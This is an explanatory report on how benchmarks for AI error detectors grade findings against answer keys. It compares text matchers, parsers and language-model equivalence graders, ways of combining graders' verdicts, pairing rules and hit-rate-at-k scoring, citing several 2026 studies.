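A grader can add up several kinds of evidence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* gives each finding points for what it shares with a planted error:

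| What the finding shares with the planted error | Points |
|---|---|
| A line number | 3 |
| A line number within five lines, but not the same one | 1 |
| Keywords from the answer key | 4 × the share of the keywords that appear in the finding |
| The type of error, from a list of five | 1 |

A finding with at least 2 points counts as a match. According to the paper, the right line number alone is enough for a match, so the grader can credit a finding that doesn't identify the error.

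Under the table, a finding that is five lines from the planted error and gives the right type of error also gets 2 points, even if it shares no keywords with the answer key. Each document in this test contains one planted error of each type, so a detector that flags something in the right general area has a fair chance of choosing the right type.

Matching a finding by keywords alone is much harder, because the finding must contain half of the keywords. These come from the description of the error, the altered text and the correct answer. If there are 20 keywords, a short, accurate finding would still need to contain ten.

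A language mismatch makes this problem worse. The documents and answer keys are in Korean, but in the first run, 20 of the 30 reviews from one of the main conditions were in English. Those reviews could match few Korean keywords and relied mostly on line numbers and error types. The paper warns that the grader may have given them too little credit. Nobody checked the grader's verdicts by hand, so the size of any effect on the comparison is unknown.

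### Why a stricter rule doesn't solve the problem

Raising a threshold or requiring more keywords removes some false acceptances, but it can also reject correct findings, which often share very little wording with the answer key. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) gives an example from a web page that displays a 3D model of a building. The answer key says users can clear measurements only with the "Clear All" button. A detector reported that users could not click the delete button beside each measurement because of a setting on its label. The benchmark counts this as a match because the setting causes the problem described in the key, but a rule based on shared words would probably reject it.

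A text matcher that relies on a list of synonyms can miss many correct answers. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether a model that changes a fact in a scientific manuscript also updates the passages that depend on it. Its matcher looks for the new value or an alternative wording from a prepared list. It gave no credit in 431 of the hardest cases, but in 295 of these (68%) the model had expressed the new fact in words that a careful reader would accept. This figure doesn't carry over to error reports, because the task isn't error detection and these were the cases where paraphrase was most likely.

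A strict rule can also accept findings that use the right words to say something else. *Identifying Concurrency Bug Reports via Linguistic Patterns* (2026) describes this problem in searches for reports of concurrency bugs, which arise when several processes run at once. One report contained the keyword "lock" three times but was a question about how a feature worked. Another described a concurrency bug without using any of the usual keywords. A rule requiring "lock" to appear three times would have accepted the first report and missed the second. Of the reports that keyword searches returned, 53.8% were relevant for one project and 36.3% for another.

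Negation and quotation are hard to exclude for the same reason. Requiring the full name of the error would not exclude finding 5. Even a rule that required an identical quotation would accept a finding that quoted the scaling sentence word for word and then complained about its grammar.

Fixed rules can accept wrong results and reject right ones, even when they check what a program does instead of what a detector writes. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce known security bugs in large programs. A simple rule that counted any crash as a success credited the strongest model with 58 successes on one program, but only 49 came from the right bug. A stricter rule also required the program to run cleanly with the developers' fix in place. Across all models and programs, it rejected 204 of 464 genuine successes, some because the fixed program still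 stopped for a harmless reason.

### Extracting the answer before matching it

A text matcher can only compare the text that an earlier step, called *parsing*, has extracted from the report. Parsing might split the report into findings, or separate a quotation from the comment about it. If it extracts the wrong text, even a perfect matching rule will give the wrong verdict.

In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) measured how much this matters in 153 data-analysis tasks. These are simpler to grade than error reports because each answer is a single number. The system under test wrote long responses that mixed code, tables and commentary, and often ended with numbered suggestions for further work. A human reviewer judged 72 of the answers right and 81 wrong.

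The researchers tried two parsers for extracting the answer. The simple parser took the last number in the response, which was often the number of a suggestion. The better parser divided the response into blocks and chose the one that shared the most words with the question, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". It then discarded numbers that were clearly something else, such as line numbers. With either parser, a strict grader accepted the answer if it was within 2% of the correct value. The researchers also tested a lenient grader, a language model that read the whole response and allowed a difference of 3%.

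| Grader | Right answers accepted (of 72) | Sensitivity | Wrong answers accepted (of 81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, last number | 19 | 26% | 0 |
| Strict, better parser | 62 | 86% | 0 |
| Lenient language model | 70 | 97% | 0 |

The better parser raised the strict grader's sensitivity by 60 percentage points, while switching to the language model added only 11 more. The lenient grader's wider tolerance may account for a little of the second gain. The reviewer also used a 3% tolerance and could see the automatic grades during a first pass, which may have made the graders look slightly more accurate than they were.

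Even the better parser could fail on an easy case. In one task, the system correctly calculated a probability of 0.61 and stated it clearly, but also printed the first rows of a table with 55 columns. The parser chose a block of code that rounded the result to two decimal places, and extracted the number 2 from it. In another run of the same task, it extracted 0.61, and the same strict grader accepted the answer.

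Asking for a clearer answer helped both graders. When the parser found no number or more than three candidates, the researchers sent a follow-up message asking the system to reply with only a number. Without these messages, sensitivity would have been 24% for the strict grader with the better parser and 35% for the language-model grader. Most of the original responses were too wordy for either grader to find an answer.

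Error-detection tests have the same weakness. *When Does a Second Model Help?* asked detectors for findings in a fixed format, but the program couldn't read nine of the reviews, and five more timed out or crashed. The first analysis scored all 14 as finding nothing. Eight came from a single condition, and leaving those out raised its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 24.6% to 27.0%. The published results exclude failed calls because they aren't reviews.

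### When a text matcher is enough

Text matchers have advantages over language models. They cost almost nothing to run, so test authors can regrade every report whenever they correct the answer key. They also always produce the same verdict for the same text, and they keep working when a company withdraws a language model that another grader depends on.

Their rules are also open to inspection. Anyone who reads the scoring table in *When Does a Second Model Help?* can work out which findings will pass without identifying the error, but nobody can list a language model's mistakes in advance in a comparable way. Zheng and Hsu argue for keeping their strict grader because it can only extract numbers that are in the response, whereas a language model might invent one. They recommend using both kinds of grader because they fail in different ways.

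A text matcher can be enough when the detector must choose from a fixed set of answers, such as the number of the first wrong step in a proof. The match criterion should then require only the location, and the published score should be compared with random guessing. If several errors could share a location, the grader needs more than the location to tell them apart.

Text matching also works well for finding a passage that a model has copied. When Xi and colleagues used a model to insert errors into papers, the model quoted the original passage that each error would replace. A program searched for those exact words and, if it found none, took the closest match. It made the replacement only if the similarity was above 0.9, and otherwise discarded the error. The strict threshold did little harm, because a false rejection only meant one fewer error in the benchmark.

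For free-text findings, a text matcher is most useful as a first filter. Paina and colleagues tested their filter on 307 findings from three code repositories. Comparing every finding with every known bug in the same repository gave 17,177 pairs, 67 of which experts had confirmed as matches. The filter kept all 67 matches and left the language model only about 460 pairs (2.7%) to judge. It would not have worked as a final grader, because about six in seven of the pairs it kept were not matches.

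Text matching shouldn't be the final test when detectors explain errors in their own words, or when there is no faulty passage to quote. Both problems arise in Litvak's psychology papers, where some of the planted errors are missing sentences. The AI agent that helped build the test tried matching methods that Litvak considered too simplistic. The final version uses a language model to decide whether each finding precisely matches a planted error.

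## Using a language model to judge whether two descriptions name the same error

An equivalence grader can credit finding 2 in the leakage example ("the scaler is fitted before the split, so test rows influence training") without a list of synonyms. It can also make mistakes that a text matcher can't, such as guessing at something the answer key leaves out.

### What the grader sees

The grader needs at least the finding and the entry in the answer key. Zhang and Abernethy gave their graders the problem, location and explanation that the detector reported, along with the authors' withdrawal note. They did not include the paper. For software bugs, Paina and colleagues give their grader a title, a file name, line numbers, a description and the surrounding code for each bug, but not the rest of the program.

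Leaving the document out of the grader's input saves money. The papers that Son and colleagues collected average about 13,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 18 images, and a grader given the paper would have to process all of that for every finding. Leaving it out also keeps the grader focused on whether the finding matches the known error. A grader that can check the paper may accept a finding because it is true, even if it is not the known error.

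The drawback is that the grader can't look anything up. Zhang and Abernethy's grader treated an unnumbered equation as equation 13 without access to the paper, so it couldn't count the equations to check.

Paina and colleagues tested whether letting the grader read the source code would have changed their results. They gave 452 pairs of bug descriptions from one code repository to a second model, Claude Opus 5, which could read the whole repository. It agreed with the original grader on 98.9% of the pairs. A person reviewed the five disagreements and sided with the original grader every time. The repository added nothing in this test, but each description already came with code and line numbers. Withdrawal notes contain much less detail, so a grader of scientific papers would probably benefit from seeing at least the passages that the note and the finding cite.

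The grader should not be given information that could bias its judgement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code, and attached notes to the first piece without changing the code. One note, which called the first piece a refined revision of the other, made a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, choose the first piece more often, whether or not it was better. On code-generation cases, the model's accuracy rose from 61% to 87% when the first piece was better, and fell from 44% to 17% when the second was better. Choosing between programs is a different task from matching errors, but a detector's name or stated confidence could sway a grader in the same way. Paina and colleagues' detectors report a severity and a confidence score for each bug, but the grader receives neither.

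### The question and the answer

The grader's instructions have to state the match criterion as a question. Zhang and Abernethy's prompt presents the finding as something a colleague noticed while reading the paper, quotes the withdrawal note, and asks whether the colleague means "exactly the same problem".

Paina and colleagues' prompt applies the repair test, but it also counts two bugs as a match if one is a subset of the other, which makes the grader more lenient. If the known error is that the authors used the whole dataset both to scale the features and to choose them, a finding about the scaling alone would match. The rule also covers findings broader than the known error, so a model could accept finding 4, "the preprocessing may bias results", because scaling is part of preprocessing. Findings that vague should be rare in their test, where a detector must give line numbers and code.

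The answer also needs a fixed form so that a program can read it. Zhang and Abernethy ask for "Yes" or "No", with an optional short explanation. Paina and colleagues ask the model to reason briefly about the evidence and then give its conclusion in a structured block. Smaller models can fail to follow the format. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs, often writing until it ran out of space. Test authors should repeat a call that returns no verdict, because counting it as a rejection would lower the detector's score for a fault in the grader.

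The following prompt applies the criterion from the leakage example:

> Decide whether the reviewer's finding below identifies the known error below in the same paper. Answer "yes" only if the finding claims that something is wrong and points to the same faulty step or statement as the known error. If you are unsure, ask whether the smallest correction of the known error would also correct the fault the finding describes. The finding may be more specific than the known error, but not more general, and it does not have to explain why the step is wrong. A shared topic, passage or technical term is not enough. Do not guess facts about the paper that neither description gives, and do not consider whether the finding is true. First, write one sentence on what is wrong in the paper according to the known error. Then write one sentence on what is wrong according to the finding, or write "nothing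 specific". Finish with one word on a separate line: "yes", "no" or "unclear".

The known error is "the authors scaled the features using the whole dataset before the training/test split". A grader that follows the instructions should answer as follows:

| Finding | What the authors did wrong, according to the finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "data leakage: normalisation statistics include the test set" | They used the test set to calculate the normalisation statistics | Yes |
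| 2. "the scaler is fitted before the split, so test rows influence training" | They fitted the scaler before splitting the data | Yes |
| 3. "data leakage: the same patients appear in both sets" | They put the same patients in both sets | No |
| 4. "the preprocessing may bias results" | Nothing specific | No |
| 5. "we checked for data leakage and found none" | Nothing specific | No |

To judge Finding 1, the grader has to know that normalisation is a way of scaling. The ban on guessing allows such background knowledge but excludes guesses about the particular paper, such as which equation is number 13.

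Having the grader write out the cause given in each description makes it harder for it to match findings 1 and 3 on the words "data leakage". It also lets a person check what the grader wrote. If the grader wrongly rejects finding 2 and its sentence about that finding is inaccurate, it misread the finding. If the sentence is accurate, the mistake is in the comparison or the criterion.

The answer "unclear" is for entries that lack the necessary detail. Test authors can send these cases to a person, and many "unclear" answers would suggest that the answer key is too vague.

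### A filter followed by a model

Paina and colleagues' grader for PROBE, their benchmark of software bugs, first applies the text filter described earlier, then uses a language model to judge the pairs the filter keeps.

The filter calculates six measures of similarity:

| What the filter compares | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers in the same file | Jaccard similarity | 0.02 |
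| Titles and descriptions | Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.57 |
| Titles, descriptions and the first 1,000 characters of code | Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.65 |
| Words in the code | Weighted Jaccard similarity | 0.60 |
| Words and names in the descriptions and code | Weighted Jaccard similarity | 0.10 |
| Names of the functions that the code calls | Weighted Jaccard similarity | 0.22 |

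Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, and is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. The weighted form of Jaccard similarity gives more weight to rare words:

weight = ln((n + 1) ÷ (d + 1)) + 1

Here n is the number of findings and known bugs in the comparison, and d is how many of them contain the word. If n is 1,000, a function name that appears in only one description has a weight of 7.2, while one that appears in 500 has 1.7. Two descriptions that share an unusual name are therefore much more likely to pass than two that share a common one.

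A pair goes to the model if any of the six measures reaches its threshold. Some thresholds are very low; for line numbers, an overlap of two lines out of 100 is enough. Low thresholds suit a filter because the model can still reject a bad pair, but any pair the filter discards is never checked.

The researchers chose the thresholds using 3,770 pairs, 217 of which the model had accepted as matches. They looked for the combination that kept all 217 while sending the model as few pairs as possible. On a separate set, the filter kept 472 of 474 matches.

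In the second stage, Gemini 3.5 Flash judges one pair per call. It receives the two descriptions but not the similarity scores, so a high score can't influence its verdict.

The validation used the 17,177 pairs from three repositories described earlier, including the 67 confirmed matches. In the first of five runs, the researchers switched the filter off and had the model judge every pair. It accepted none of the 16,708 pairs that the filter would have removed, so using the filter would not have changed the result. In each run, the grader found 65 or 66 of the 67 matches and wrongly accepted at most one other pair. On average, it found 97.6% of the matches, and 98.8% of the pairs it accepted were true matches. Paina and colleagues call these figures recall and precision, but they measure how well the grader matches descriptions, not how well the detectors find errors.

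The five runs cost $94, or about half a cent per judged pair. At that price, judging every pair would cost about $275 per 1,000 findings, whereas Paina and colleagues report a cost of $5–8 with the filter.

These results are very good, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had partly tuned one threshold on the same three repositories. Each validation pair also consisted of two detector findings, whereas the benchmark compares a finding with an entry in the answer key. This difference matters less than it otherwise would, because a model writes the entries in the same format as the findings, with a location, a description and code. Few answer keys for scientific papers are so detailed, so a similar grader might do worse with them.

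### How equivalence graders compare with other metrics

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 code reviews in which reviewers and programmers exchange several rounds of comments and changes. Before choosing a metric, the researchers had four senior developers label a random 10% of the tested models' comments by whether they identified the known defects. They then measured how well several automatic metrics agreed with those labels.

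Two of the metrics measure shared wording. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words. The other two metrics use a language model. In one, the model scores a comment's general quality, including its usefulness, relevance and clarity. In the other, the model judges whether the comment identifies a specific known defect, which makes this metric an equivalence grader.

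| Metric | Model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | none | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | none | 0.27 |
| Quality score | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.55 |
| Quality score | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.58 |
| Quality score | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.60 |
| Equivalence grader | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 |
| Equivalence grader | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 |
| Equivalence grader | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.73 |

It would be easy to misread 0.70 and 0.67 as the proportion of comments that Claude and Gemini graded correctly. They are values of quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With yes-or-no verdicts, it is the same as the ordinary kappa:

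kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The invented grader from the start of this report judged 282 of 300 findings correctly (94%). But it rejected 78% of the findings and the careful readers rejected 80%, so they would often agree by chance. Chance agreement is 0.22 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.80, or 66.8%, which gives a kappa of 0.82. A grader with a kappa of 0.70 may therefore be right far more than 70% of the time.

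Agreement depended more on the question than on the model. Asking about a specific defect instead of general quality raised agreement by 0.12 or 0.13 for each of the three models. Switching models while keeping the question the same changed it by at most 0.06. A comment can be clear, relevant and useful without mentioning the known defect, so a quality score is a poor measure of whether the comment identifies that defect.

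The results support using an equivalence grader instead of a wording metric for free-text comments. However, even the best-scoring grader disagreed substantially with the developers, and Zheng and colleagues used it for all their later results.

### How equivalence graders go wrong

A grader may accept two descriptions because they are about the same thing, even though they report different faults. Findings 1 and 3 in the leakage example share a technical term. In software, the shared material is often code. Paina and colleagues expand each code excerpt in their answer key to the whole function around the bug, so two separate bugs in one function can have identical excerpts. When they use a model to merge duplicate entries in the key, they warn it in the prompt that matching excerpts and line numbers are weak evidence, and tell it to compare how each bug arises, what triggers it and what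 goes wrong. They don't include this warning in the prompt for grading detectors' findings.

Graders can also report a connection that doesn't exist, as in the equation 13 case. Zhang and Abernethy's prompt required certainty for a "Yes", and "extremely likely" does not meet that standard.

Some models are more lenient graders than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the guess about equation 13, accepted more findings than OpenAI's o3 for every detector in the test. It also responded much less to the instruction to say no by default, and it most needed the phrase "exactly the same problem". Zhang and Abernethy did not study wording systematically, but their experience suggests that a prompt may work for one model and not for another. Test authors who replace a grader's model should therefore check the new model's verdicts, even if they keep the prompt.

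The same model can also give different verdicts on the same input. Zhao and colleagues ran each comparison twice with identical instructions. A small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same verdict 91% of the time on code repair, 84% on code generation and 71% on unit tests, which are short checks that a program works. Random choices between the two options would match 50% of the time. Paina and colleagues' grader was far more stable. Each later run agreed with the first on at least 99.8% of the filtered pairs, so at most about one verdict changed. The tasks and models differ too much to identify the cause, but stability varies enough that test authors should measure it on their own task.

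A grader may also favour findings from its own model family. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple form of this bias by labelling the better piece of code as the work of the grader's own family. If the grader favoured its family, its accuracy should have risen. A GPT model's accuracy instead fell by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the task. The small Qwen models showed small, mixed effects on most tasks. However, this method tests only the effect of stating authorship. A grader could still find descriptions written in its own style easier to follow.

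FLAWS, a benchmark of planted errors by Xi and colleagues, allows a rough check for whether graders favour their own answers. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted the errors, and each graded the detectors' answers on the errors it had planted. Both were also tested as detectors. With up to ten excerpts allowed, GPT 5 beat DeepSeek Reasoner by 4.7 percentage points when Gemini was the grader, but by only 2.6 when GPT 5 graded itself. This gives no sign of favouritism but doesn't rule it out, because GPT 5 was at a disadvantage on its own errors, as the benchmark keeps only those it had failed to find again. The researchers left results where a model graded itself out of their main ranking, which is a sensible precaution whenever a grader comes from the same model family as a detector.

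### Simple and elaborate prompts

Adding an instruction to the prompt for each of these failures may not help, because a more elaborate grading method isn't always more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading open-ended answers, using five models and four benchmarks that experts had already graded.

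The simplest method, a single rubric, worked best, reducing grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the criteria into separate parts consistently did worse. So did metaprompting, in which a model helps write the grading prompt, and automatic prompt optimisation with DSPy. These last two often added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to artificial validation data. A method based on a list of items sometimes helped smaller models or tasks with many criteria, but had no consistent advantage.

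The RAND results are a good reason to start with a single clear prompt and to keep an addition only if it improves agreement with people on findings that the test authors did not use to write it. They don't show that a short prompt is best for matching errors, or that test authors should remove a phrase like "exactly the same problem", because the tasks differ. The RAND graders scored the quality of one answer at a time, without a reference answer, while an equivalence grader compares two descriptions and usually gives a yes-or-no verdict.

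### Combining verdicts

Test authors can combine two graders' verdicts in two main ways. A "both" rule credits a finding only if both graders accept it. An "either" rule credits it if at least one does.

Suppose that two graders each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and that their mistakes are independent, so that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other will make it too. Under the "both" rule, a true match must get past both graders, while a non-match gets credit only if both are wrong:

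sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81  specificity = 1 − (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.9975

Under the "either" rule, a true match loses credit only if both graders miss it, while a non-match must be rejected by both:

sensitivity = 1 − (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.99  specificity = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

The table shows the results of applying these rules, and a majority vote of three such graders, to the invented test with 60 true matches and 240 non-matches. The counts are averages, so they aren't always whole numbers.

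| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | True matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0.90 | 0.95 | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Both of two | 0.81 | 0.9975 | 48.6 | 0.6 | 49.2 |
| Either of two | 0.99 | 0.9025 | 59.4 | 23.4 | 82.8 |
| Two or more of three | 0.972 | 0.993 | 58.3 | 1.7 | 60.1 |

The "both" rule makes the detector look worse than it is, and the "either" rule makes it look much better. The majority vote gives almost exactly the right total, partly because its few mistakes in each direction happen to cancel out.

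Real graders do worse than this because their mistakes are not independent. Some findings are hard for any grader, such as a correct finding in unusual terms or a vague one that almost fits. Graders also share the same answer key and often the same prompt, and their models may have learned from similar text. If two graders always give the same verdict, both rules have the single grader's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. If the graders only tend to make the same mistakes, the "both" rule has a sensitivity between 0.81 and 0.90 and a specificity between 0.95 and 0.9975. The "either" rule has a sensitivity between 0.90 and 0.99 and a specificity between 0.9025 and 0.95.

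Rerunning the same grader helps even less if it keeps misjudging the same findings. All the mistakes in Paina and colleagues' five runs involved the same three pairs. A majority vote over repeated runs can't correct a verdict that is wrong every time, although it can settle one that varies.

Zhang and Abernethy counted a finding as a hit only if both of their graders accepted it. This guarded against Gemini's leniency, but the result was close to using o3 alone. The best detector's hit rate was 48.2% under the joint rule and 50.2% under o3. They had planned to use a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but dropped it because it had found few errors as a detector. Dropping it may have been unnecessary, since matching two descriptions is easier than finding an error in a paper.

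One of the two checks can work without a language model. Son and colleagues count a finding as correct only if its location matches the answer key and GPT-4.1 confirms that it describes the same error. These checks use different evidence, so they are less likely to fail together than two models given the same prompt. Like requiring quotations, this method can reject a correct description because it cites another passage affected by the error.

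Xi and colleagues' grader combines edit distance with a language model and accepts a match if either method does. They compared its verdicts with human labels in 253 cases where two annotators agreed. It accepted 62 of the 63 hits and rejected 184 of the 190 misses. The six false acceptances outnumber the one false rejection, as one would expect from such a rule. The grader therefore counted 68 hits instead of 63, which raises the measured hit rate from 24.9% to 26.9%. The comparison leaves out another 32 cases in which the annotators disagreed, and these would probably be harder for a grader too.

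## Scoring reports that list several possible errors

An equivalence grader compares one finding with one known error. If a report contains ten findings about a paper with three known errors, the grader judges 30 pairs, and the test designers must then turn those verdicts into a score. The same verdicts can produce very different scores, depending on how many known errors a single finding can match and how unmatched findings count.

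### Pairing findings with known errors

Suppose the authors of the leakage paper made three mistakes. They used the whole dataset, including the test patients, to scale the features, to fill in missing values and to choose which features to keep. A detector submits three findings, and a lenient grader gives these verdicts:

| Finding | Scaling | Missing values | Choice of features |
|---|---|---|---|
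| A. "all the preprocessing used the test patients' data" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| B. "the scaler is fitted before the split" | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| C. "the average blood pressure used for scaling includes test patients" | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

If every acceptance counts, finding A earns credit for all three errors without naming any of them. *One-to-one pairing* prevents this by matching each finding to at most one known error and each known error to at most one finding. *When Does a Second Model Help?* applies the same limits to its planted errors.

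Test authors usually want the pairing that credits as many known errors as possible. Imagine the findings in one column and the known errors in another, with a line joining each accepted pair. This is a bipartite graph, and the task is to keep as many lines as possible without letting any two share an end. A program can do it by reassigning findings:

1. Give finding A the scaling error.
2. Finding B matches only the scaling error, which A already has. A also matches the missing-values error, so move A there and give the scaling error to B.
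3. Finding C also matches only the scaling error. B has no other match to move to, so C stays unpaired.

This gives two pairs, the most possible. Without the reassignment in step 2, A would keep the scaling error and B would have no match. So if a program credits findings in the order listed and never reassigns them, a broad finding near the top can prevent a precise one below it from getting credit.

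| Rule | Known errors found | Recall | Findings credited | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every acceptance counts | 3 of 3 | 100% | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| One-to-one, in listed order | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| One-to-one, as many pairs as possible | 2 of 3 | 67% | 2 of 3 | 67% |

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses the last of these rules to score AI agents that search computer systems for security holes. The grader can match a finding with several entries in the answer key, because the finding or the entry may be too vague to identify a single match. The pairing step then stops broad or repeated findings from adding extra hits. Xu and colleagues do the same for flaws in AI-generated videos, and also allow partial matches to be paired.

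One-to-one pairing limits the effect of a false acceptance but doesn't correct it. In the example, finding A still gets credit for the missing values, which it never mentions. The rule can also be too harsh, since a finding that correctly named all three mistakes in one sentence would earn only one hit. Test authors should split such findings before grading. Finding C is true but lowers precision because it is a duplicate, which is a reason to count duplicates separately from wrong findings.

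Paina and colleagues score software bugs without one-to-one pairing. Their recall counts every known bug that matches at least one finding, and their precision counts every finding that matches at least one known bug. Under this rule, repeating a correct finding doesn't lower the detector's score, and one finding can be credited with several bugs. The risk is smaller than in the example because each finding must include line numbers and code.

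A pairing rule can take into account that some matches are better than others. *Spotlight* (2025), another test on generated videos, scores each pair of a predicted and a known error, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The final score is the average over the matched pairs, so a detector that matched one error very well and missed nine could score highly. Interpreting the average requires knowing the share of known errors matched, which *Spotlight* also reports.

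A language model can also do the pairing itself. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) tests detectors that look for statements in a summary that its source text doesn't support. GPT-4o receives the full lists of findings and known errors and matches them in one call per report, instead of one call per pair. 95% of the model's matches agreed with human pairings, and it found 92% of the matches that people had made.

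### Hit rate within the first k findings

Many tests have one known error per document. The simplest score is then the *hit rate at k*:

hit rate at k = documents with a match among the first k findings ÷ all documents

The detector has to list its findings in order of importance for this to be useful. Xi and colleagues ask for such a ranking in FLAWS, their benchmark of errors planted in machine-learning papers, and treat k as a measure of a human reviewer's effort, since each extra finding is another passage to check. Their results for five models from 2025 show how much the choice of k matters:

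| Detector | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 | Median number of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 4 |

DeepSeek and Grok are level at k = 3, but DeepSeek is almost 12 points ahead at k = 10. Grok usually stops after four or five findings, so it can gain little from a larger k. Grok is the better choice for a reviewer with time to check one passage, and DeepSeek for one who can check ten. Xi and colleagues produce a single ranking by fitting a statistical model at each k from 1 to 10 and averaging each detector's estimated ability across those values.

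The hit rate at k measures only whether a match appears, so a match in first place counts the same as one in tenth, and wrong findings aren't penalised. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reviewers of scientific papers, adds a separate score for the order of the findings. Each valid flaw contributes its weight (2 if critical, 1 if minor) divided by log₂(position + 1), and the total is divided by the total for the best possible order. With one critical and one minor flaw, putting the minor one first gives 0.86 instead of 1. Because the wrong order can still score this close to 1, it is hard to tell reviewers apart. Human reviewers averaged 0.975 and one of the automated systems 0.969.

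A similar-looking measure, *pass@K*, counts repeated runs instead of findings. Son and colleagues use it in SPOT, their benchmark of confirmed errors in published papers, to measure the share of known errors that a detector finds in at least one of K runs. OpenAI's o3 scored 18.4% with one run and 37.8% with four, but a user would have to read all four reports to get the benefit of the extra runs.

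### Limits on the number and length of findings

Without limits, a detector could guarantee a hit by flagging every sentence in the paper or by returning the whole paper as one excerpt. To prevent both, Xi and colleagues limit detectors in FLAWS to ten excerpts, each no longer than the longest passage in the key. The detector's instructions state the length limit, which reveals a little about the answer.

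A scoring rule can discourage long excerpts without a fixed limit on length. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of models that mark errors in translations, compares two ways of crediting a marked passage. One gives full credit if the passage shares at least one character with the known error. The other gives credit in proportion to the overlap. If a detector marks 20 characters to cover a five-character error, its precision is 100% under the first rule and 25% under the second. Its recall is 100% under both. Proportional credit works for marked passages but not for explanations, where extra words may be useful.

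Detectors allowed ten findings don't all report ten, as the medians in FLAWS show. The number of findings can vary more when there is no limit. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the average number of comments on a set of conference papers ranged from 3.7, for a single-prompt reviewer, to 19. Two of the tools in that comparison return only five to ten high-priority comments per paper, and both scored poorly on recall of planted errors. According to the paper, recall may not capture their full value, since they were built to select the most important problems.

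Recall should be reported with the number of findings. Paina and colleagues found that the number of findings accounted for most of the differences in recall between detectors, with a correlation of 0.94, while precision hardly changed. When they instead gave one detector a single prompt for each repository, it produced 65 findings across all 20 repositories. Its precision was 32.3%, but it found only 0.9% of the known bugs.

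### Why long reports gain from a lenient grader

Every wrong finding gives the grader another chance to make a mistake in the detector's favour. If the grader falsely accepts each wrong finding with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one undeserved hit in a report of n wrong findings is:

chance of an undeserved hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of accepting one wrong finding | 3 findings | 4 findings | 9 findings | 10 findings |
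|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 8% | 17% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 19% | 37% | 40% |

Even a grader with 98% specificity would credit almost one in five reports that list ten findings but miss the error.

This can give two equally good detectors different scores. Suppose both find the known error in 30% of documents, but one always lists four findings and the other nine. At a false-acceptance rate of 2% per finding, the shorter reports get undeserved hits in about 8% of the remaining documents and the longer ones in about 17%. The published hit rates would be roughly 35% and 42%.

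In FLAWS, the detectors' median number of findings ranged from four to nine, so this problem could affect its scores. The size of the effect also depends on how often the grader accepts a wrong finding. The human check of the FLAWS grader suggests that the average effect was small, since the grader wrongly credited only 6 of 190 reports (3%) that had missed the error. However, the published comparison doesn't separate long reports from short ones.

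The formula also overstates the risk when a grader's mistakes tend to occur together. A vague entry in the key might lead the grader to accept several wrong findings in one report, but they would still produce only one undeserved hit. If the grader always accepted all ten wrong findings or none, the chance of an undeserved hit would stay at 2%. Comparing detectors at a small k, such as 3, reduces the problem because most of them then have the same number of chances to score a hit.

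### Findings that match nothing in the key

When a finding matches no known error, either the detector is wrong or the key is incomplete. In SPOT, released in May 2025, Son and colleagues treat the key as complete and count every unmatched finding as false, including one that cites the right location but describes a different error. They justify this with case studies in which experts examined the models' output and found mistakes like those students make. The benchmark covers ten fields, but the case studies cover only mathematics and materials science, so the assumption has less support in the other fields.

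The rule also puts a low ceiling on precision. Of the 83 papers in SPOT, 76 have only one known error. A report with five findings on one of these papers can't exceed 20% precision, even if all five are correct. The highest precision in the test was 6.1%, and that figure alone doesn't show how many of the other findings were wrong. Son and colleagues recommend that readers who doubt the key is complete give more weight to recall.

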